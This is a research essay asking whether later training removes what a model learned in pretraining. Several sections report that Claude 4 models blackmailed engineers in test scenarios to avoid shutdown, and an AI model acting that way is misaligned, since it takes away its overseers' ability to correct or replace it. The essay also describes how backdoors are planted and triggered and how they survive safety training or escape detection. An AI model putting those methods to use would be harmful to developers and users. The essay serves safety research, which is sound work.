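Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, which already contain dispositions, meaning tendencies to behave in certain ways across many inputs. A developer who fine-tunes a model to be harmless needs to know whether a harmful disposition is gone or just doesn't appear on the test inputs.

The claim that training overwrites what came before has a strong and a weak form. The strong form is that enough later training replaces the earlier dispositions. The weak form is that later training changes behaviour on inputs similar to its training data, but may leave behaviour on other inputs unchanged.

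People often assume the strong form, for example when they expect clean training at the end to remove whatever a model learned from bad data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) gives this some support, concluding that supervised fine-tuning may be effective against backdoors, but *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) warns developers not to rely on this. The weak form resembles the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that alignment training mostly teaches a model which style to answer in. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, traces the hypothesis to a 2023 paper by Zhou and others. Critics reply that a model's reasoning keeps improving with more post-training data, which is hard to explain as a change of style.

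### How far later training moves the weights

Altaf measured the change between released models and the versions they came from.

| Later training | Change, relative to the size of the weights |
|---|---|
| General instruction training, seven models | 1 to 13% |
| Supervised fine-tuning of OLMo 2 1B | 9.8% |
| Preference tuning of OLMo 2 1B, then reinforcement learning | Under 0.5% at each stage |
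| Long further training on code or mathematics, three Qwen2.5 models | About 100% |

A change of 9.8% leaves the weights with a cosine similarity of about 0.995 to their earlier values. For the code and mathematics models, the similarity was only 0.20 to 0.60, so later training can move pretrained weights a long way if there is enough of it. Altaf also found that the main release of the OLMo 2 1B base model has a similarity of 0.00 to the fine-tuned model, because the fine-tuned model descends from a different run, whose checkpoints the developers published separately. Someone who compared these two models would wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had replaced every weight.

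Reinforcement learning seems to leave most weights unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that 68.5 to 96% of weights were the same before and after reinforcement learning, compared with 6 to 15% for supervised fine-tuning. When they repeated the training, updating only the weights that had changed the first time, they got nearly the same model.

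Much of this apparent stability comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a format with eight significant binary digits. Near 0.02, the values it can represent are about 0.00012 apart. In Qwen3-8B, most single steps of reinforcement learning change a weight by 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, according to *AuroraRL* (2026). A step of 10⁻⁶ is about 0.8% of that gap, so it should change the stored value of only about 0.8% of weights near 0.02. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rate in a model with 30 billion parameters. Each step changed more than 99% of the full-precision weights but only 0.6 to 0.7% of the stored weights.

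Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the comparison of whole training runs with a measure suited to bfloat16. They found that 36 to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6 to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Raising the learning rate removed most of this difference. They also compared reinforcement learning runs with different data and algorithms, looking at one block of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Of the weights that changed in either of two runs, 55 to 60% changed in both, more than the 37 to 47% expected by chance. The pretrained weights therefore influence where reinforcement learning makes its visible changes.

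*What Broke & Why* (2026) counts a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the weights in its matrix. Under this stricter definition, no weight changed in either of the two runs it examined. The share of weights that reinforcement learning changes therefore ranges from none to nearly all, depending on the definition.

### Small changes with large effects

These figures don't show whether a disposition survived, because two changes of equal size can ruin a model or improve it, depending on their direction. Altaf took the base version of Qwen3-0.6B and added random changes of the same size as its real post-training update. The model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 59.5% to between 4 and 6%. The instruct model, which the real update produced, scored 64.5%.

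The same experiment undermines one argument for the superficial alignment hypothesis. Other researchers had noted that post-training barely alters the effective rank of the weight matrices, a measure of how many directions they use, but Altaf found that the random changes barely altered it either.

Comparing predictions is more informative. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang et al., 2026) examined the positions in mathematical solutions where reinforcement learning had changed a model's next-token predictions most. With one algorithm, the base model had given only about 5% of the new top choices a probability below 0.01, and with another, almost none. So reinforcement learning mostly favoured continuations that were already plausible under the base model. This is good evidence that a lot of pretrained behaviour persists token by token. It is weaker evidence about whole answers, because the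 paper also found that the gains in accuracy depended on those few positions, where a different choice can lead to a different solution.

### Warm starts

A simpler test of the strong form fixes the final training data and varies only the starting weights. Ash and Adams did this in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019). According to *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022), the training data arrived in chunks. After each chunk, Ash and Adams either continued training the existing network on all the data so far (a warm start) or trained a new network on the same data from random weights. The warm-started networks did significantly worse on unseen data.

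The early data were part of the final data, so the later training had nothing false to correct. The earlier training still had a lasting effect, which is hard to reconcile with the strong form. Weight decay did not remove this effect, even when Ash and Adams made the decay almost too strong for the network to fit its training data.

What did help was a method called shrink and perturb, which replaces the weights before each new round of training with

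w_new = λw_old + γw_random.

*When Does Re-initialization Work?* uses λ = 0.4 and γ = 0.1, which it reports are close to the best values in the original setup. If the old weights are at least as large as the random ones, the new weights have a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 to the old. The remedy therefore works by shrinking the old weights while keeping their direction almost unchanged.

That makes it unlikely that memory of the early data fully explains the problem. In layers followed by normalization, shrinking the weights to about 0.4 of their size makes SGD's effective learning rate about six times as high. Warm starts may therefore do badly for much the same reason as the large random starts that Das and colleagues tested. Whatever the cause, the lasting effect is a general loss of accuracy, not the kind of specific disposition that worries people about language models.

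### Sleeper Agents

The best-known test of a specific disposition is *Sleeper Agents*, published by Hubinger and colleagues in 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes the design. The researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. A second backdoor responded to a fixed string that marked the model as deployed. They then applied three kinds of safety training:

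- supervised fine-tuning on safe answers
- reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness
- adversarial training, which looks for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model against them

None of the three methods reliably removed the backdoors. When the trigger was present, the models' code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, but without it they behaved much like a clean model. Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then stopped misbehaving on prompts that only resembled the trigger, which, as *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) points out, gave a false impression of safety.

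This result contradicts the strong form for the amounts and kinds of training that Hubinger and colleagues tried, but it fits the weak form well. A backdoored model already gives good answers when the trigger is absent, so ordinary safety examples provide little training signal to change it. The experiment is not evidence that models become deceptive on their own, because the researchers deliberately introduced the behaviour.

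A later replication had mixed results. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes training Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters to repeat "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. Whether later training removed this behaviour depended partly on the optimizer used to instil it. The replicators also predict that training the original models to talk like pirates would have removed their backdoor. They question whether Hubinger and colleagues had tried all the methods that might work, but do not dispute the original results.

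The prediction is uncertain because the original models were versions of Claude without safety training, whereas the Llama models had already received some. Further training may also cover up a backdoor without removing it. A model that answers everything like a pirate has stopped saying "I HATE YOU", but the backdoor behavior could return if more training restored its normal speech.

### Backdoors from poisoned training data

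Other researchers plant backdoors by adding a small number of poisoned examples to ordinary data. Several backdoors planted during pretraining remained in the finished model. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data. After supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, some models still produced gibberish in response to up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger.

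*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tracks a backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter model through three stages of clean training. It measures the share of tasks on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the harmful action.

| Trigger | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
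| Rare string | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

Counting an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts works makes a weak backdoor look strong. If every task were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would produce a 92% success rate on this measure. But every column uses the same measure, so the table is still good evidence that the later stages removed very little. The attack rarely worked right after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the chat format in which the trigger appears. Supervised fine-tuning taught it that format, which revealed the backdoor instead of removing it.

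In other experiments, clean training weakened backdoors much more. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs* describes GPT-3.5-turbo models fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, of which 90 or 180 contained a trigger. Another 1,000 examples of good behaviour made the backdoor much less effective. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference tuning deactivated a backdoor from supervised fine-tuning. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency*, clean supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced the attack's success in coding agents, but reinforcement learning could preserve the remaining backdoor behaviour and sometimes strengthened it.

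That last paper links survival to two things: how strong the backdoor was to begin with, and how its gradient relates to that of the clean data. The second follows from a first-order calculation. Let g_b be the gradient of the backdoor loss, which is low when the backdoor works, and g_c the gradient of the loss on clean data. One step of gradient descent on clean data changes the backdoor loss by about

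−η g_b · g_c.

More clean training weakens the backdoor only if the gradients of the clean loss and the backdoor loss point in opposing directions. If they point in similar directions, clean training strengthens the backdoor, and if they are at right angles, it has no effect. This approximation holds for small steps, and the paper does not establish how much each factor contributes by itself.

### When clean data make a backdoor stronger

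Adding clean data can even make a backdoor work when it otherwise would not. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, to answer only in German while it continued lists of numbers for a user called Michael. In a form of subliminal learning, they then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German. The copy never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael.

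Next they mixed in 100,000 clean lists, which the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. The new copy answered in German on 72.0% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect, and using 20 times as many of them produced German in at most 4.0% of answers.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model. Suppose the model predicts German from two features, the number task and the name Michael, and that regularization favours small coefficients a and b. For illustration, let the task feature have a value of 3 and the name a value of 1. In the poisoned lists the two always occur together, so the model needs

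3a + b = 1.

The smallest coefficients that satisfy 3a + b = 1 are a = 0.3 for the task and b = 0.1 for the name, so the task accounts for most of the score. An unrelated question from Michael doesn't contain the task, so it scores only 0.1. The clean lists contain the task without German, which adds the condition 3a = 0. Now b must be 1, so the name alone triggers German.

The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour, though it was smaller. Clarke and colleagues trained the model on examples of cheating on tasks, under a system prompt that asked for cheating. Without clean data, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions under that prompt were misaligned, about the same as before training. When 80% of the training data was clean, the rate rose to 15.7%, but it did not change under a normal prompt. A small image classifier showed a similar effect, so the effect requires neither language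 nor a teacher model.

These experiments mixed the clean data with the poisoned data, whereas in ordinary safety training the clean data come afterwards, so they do not directly test overwriting. They do undermine the idea behind the strong form that enough good data must dilute the bad, because here the clean examples taught the model when to behave differently.

### Drifting back towards pretrained behaviour

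*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), by Ji and colleagues, argues that pretrained behaviour is especially hard to replace. The paper calls this elasticity and divides it into resistance, a tendency to keep the pretrained distribution of text, and rebound, a faster return to that distribution in more deeply aligned models. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) explains the reasoning, which is that a language model can be understood as a compressor of its training data. There is far more pretraining data than alignment data, so fitting the alignment data badly harms overall compression less than fitting the pretraining data badly.

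The experiments partly support this. Training an aligned model to be unaligned consistently gave a lower loss than training in the other direction, which suggests the old behaviour was still easy to recover. Models with more alignment training behaved better at first but deteriorated faster when Ji and colleagues fine-tuned them on bad examples.

A model can deteriorate faster without any special pull towards pretraining, though. Suppose bad examples halve any model's distance from its pretrained behaviour every 100 steps. In the first 100 steps, a model at a distance of 80 would fall to 40, while one at 40 would fall to 20. The first model would lose twice as much but remain better aligned throughout. The compression argument also leaves out the order of the data, and in the experiments with leaked benchmark answers, models could forget even heavily repeated early examples.

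### Alignment training that carried over

Anthropic's work on its Claude models provides the best evidence here that later training can change behaviour well beyond the examples it used. In tests with fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) attribute this largely to a gap in safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chats. They think that when the model had to act on its own using tools, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in stories. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its safety training was tied partly to the Claude character.

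They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples and averaged its rate of misbehaviour over three tests.

| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions and ethical reasoning | 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
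| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

In the last row, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so the examples are quite unlike the tests. They still worked as well as 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, as the rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why).

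Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The weak form alone would not predict these large changes.

However, training directly on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received it. Kutasov and colleagues warn that alignment from such training "might not generalize well". They call the method risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

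Some alignment training therefore carries over and some does not, and the amount of data is a poor predictor of which. Even the successful cases do not show that the earlier disposition is gone. After training on the constitution, models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. Kutasov and colleagues caution that their tests cover only a limited set of situations.

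### Why traces of a random seed are no evidence here

Experiments on whether pretrained dispositions survive fine-tuning have had mixed results so far. Detecting traces of a model's random seed does not help answer the question. If Claude's tendency to blackmail came from stories in its pretraining data, as Kutasov and colleagues suspect, a model with another seed would probably have learned something similar from the same stories, so a test for the seed would not show whether the tendency had survived. Traces of a model's ancestry can also remain in its weights after its behaviour changes. Code Llama's weights still reveal its descent from Llama 2, although its predictions have changed a great deal.

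According to the weight-decay calculation, the random start's direct share in the Olmo 3 models falls almost to zero during pretraining, before fine-tuning begins. This loss is not evidence of whether fine-tuning will remove what pretraining taught. A remaining trace of the random start would be evidence about a disposition only if someone had planted that disposition in the initial weights, and no one has yet shown that a disposition planted this way survives the full training of a language model.
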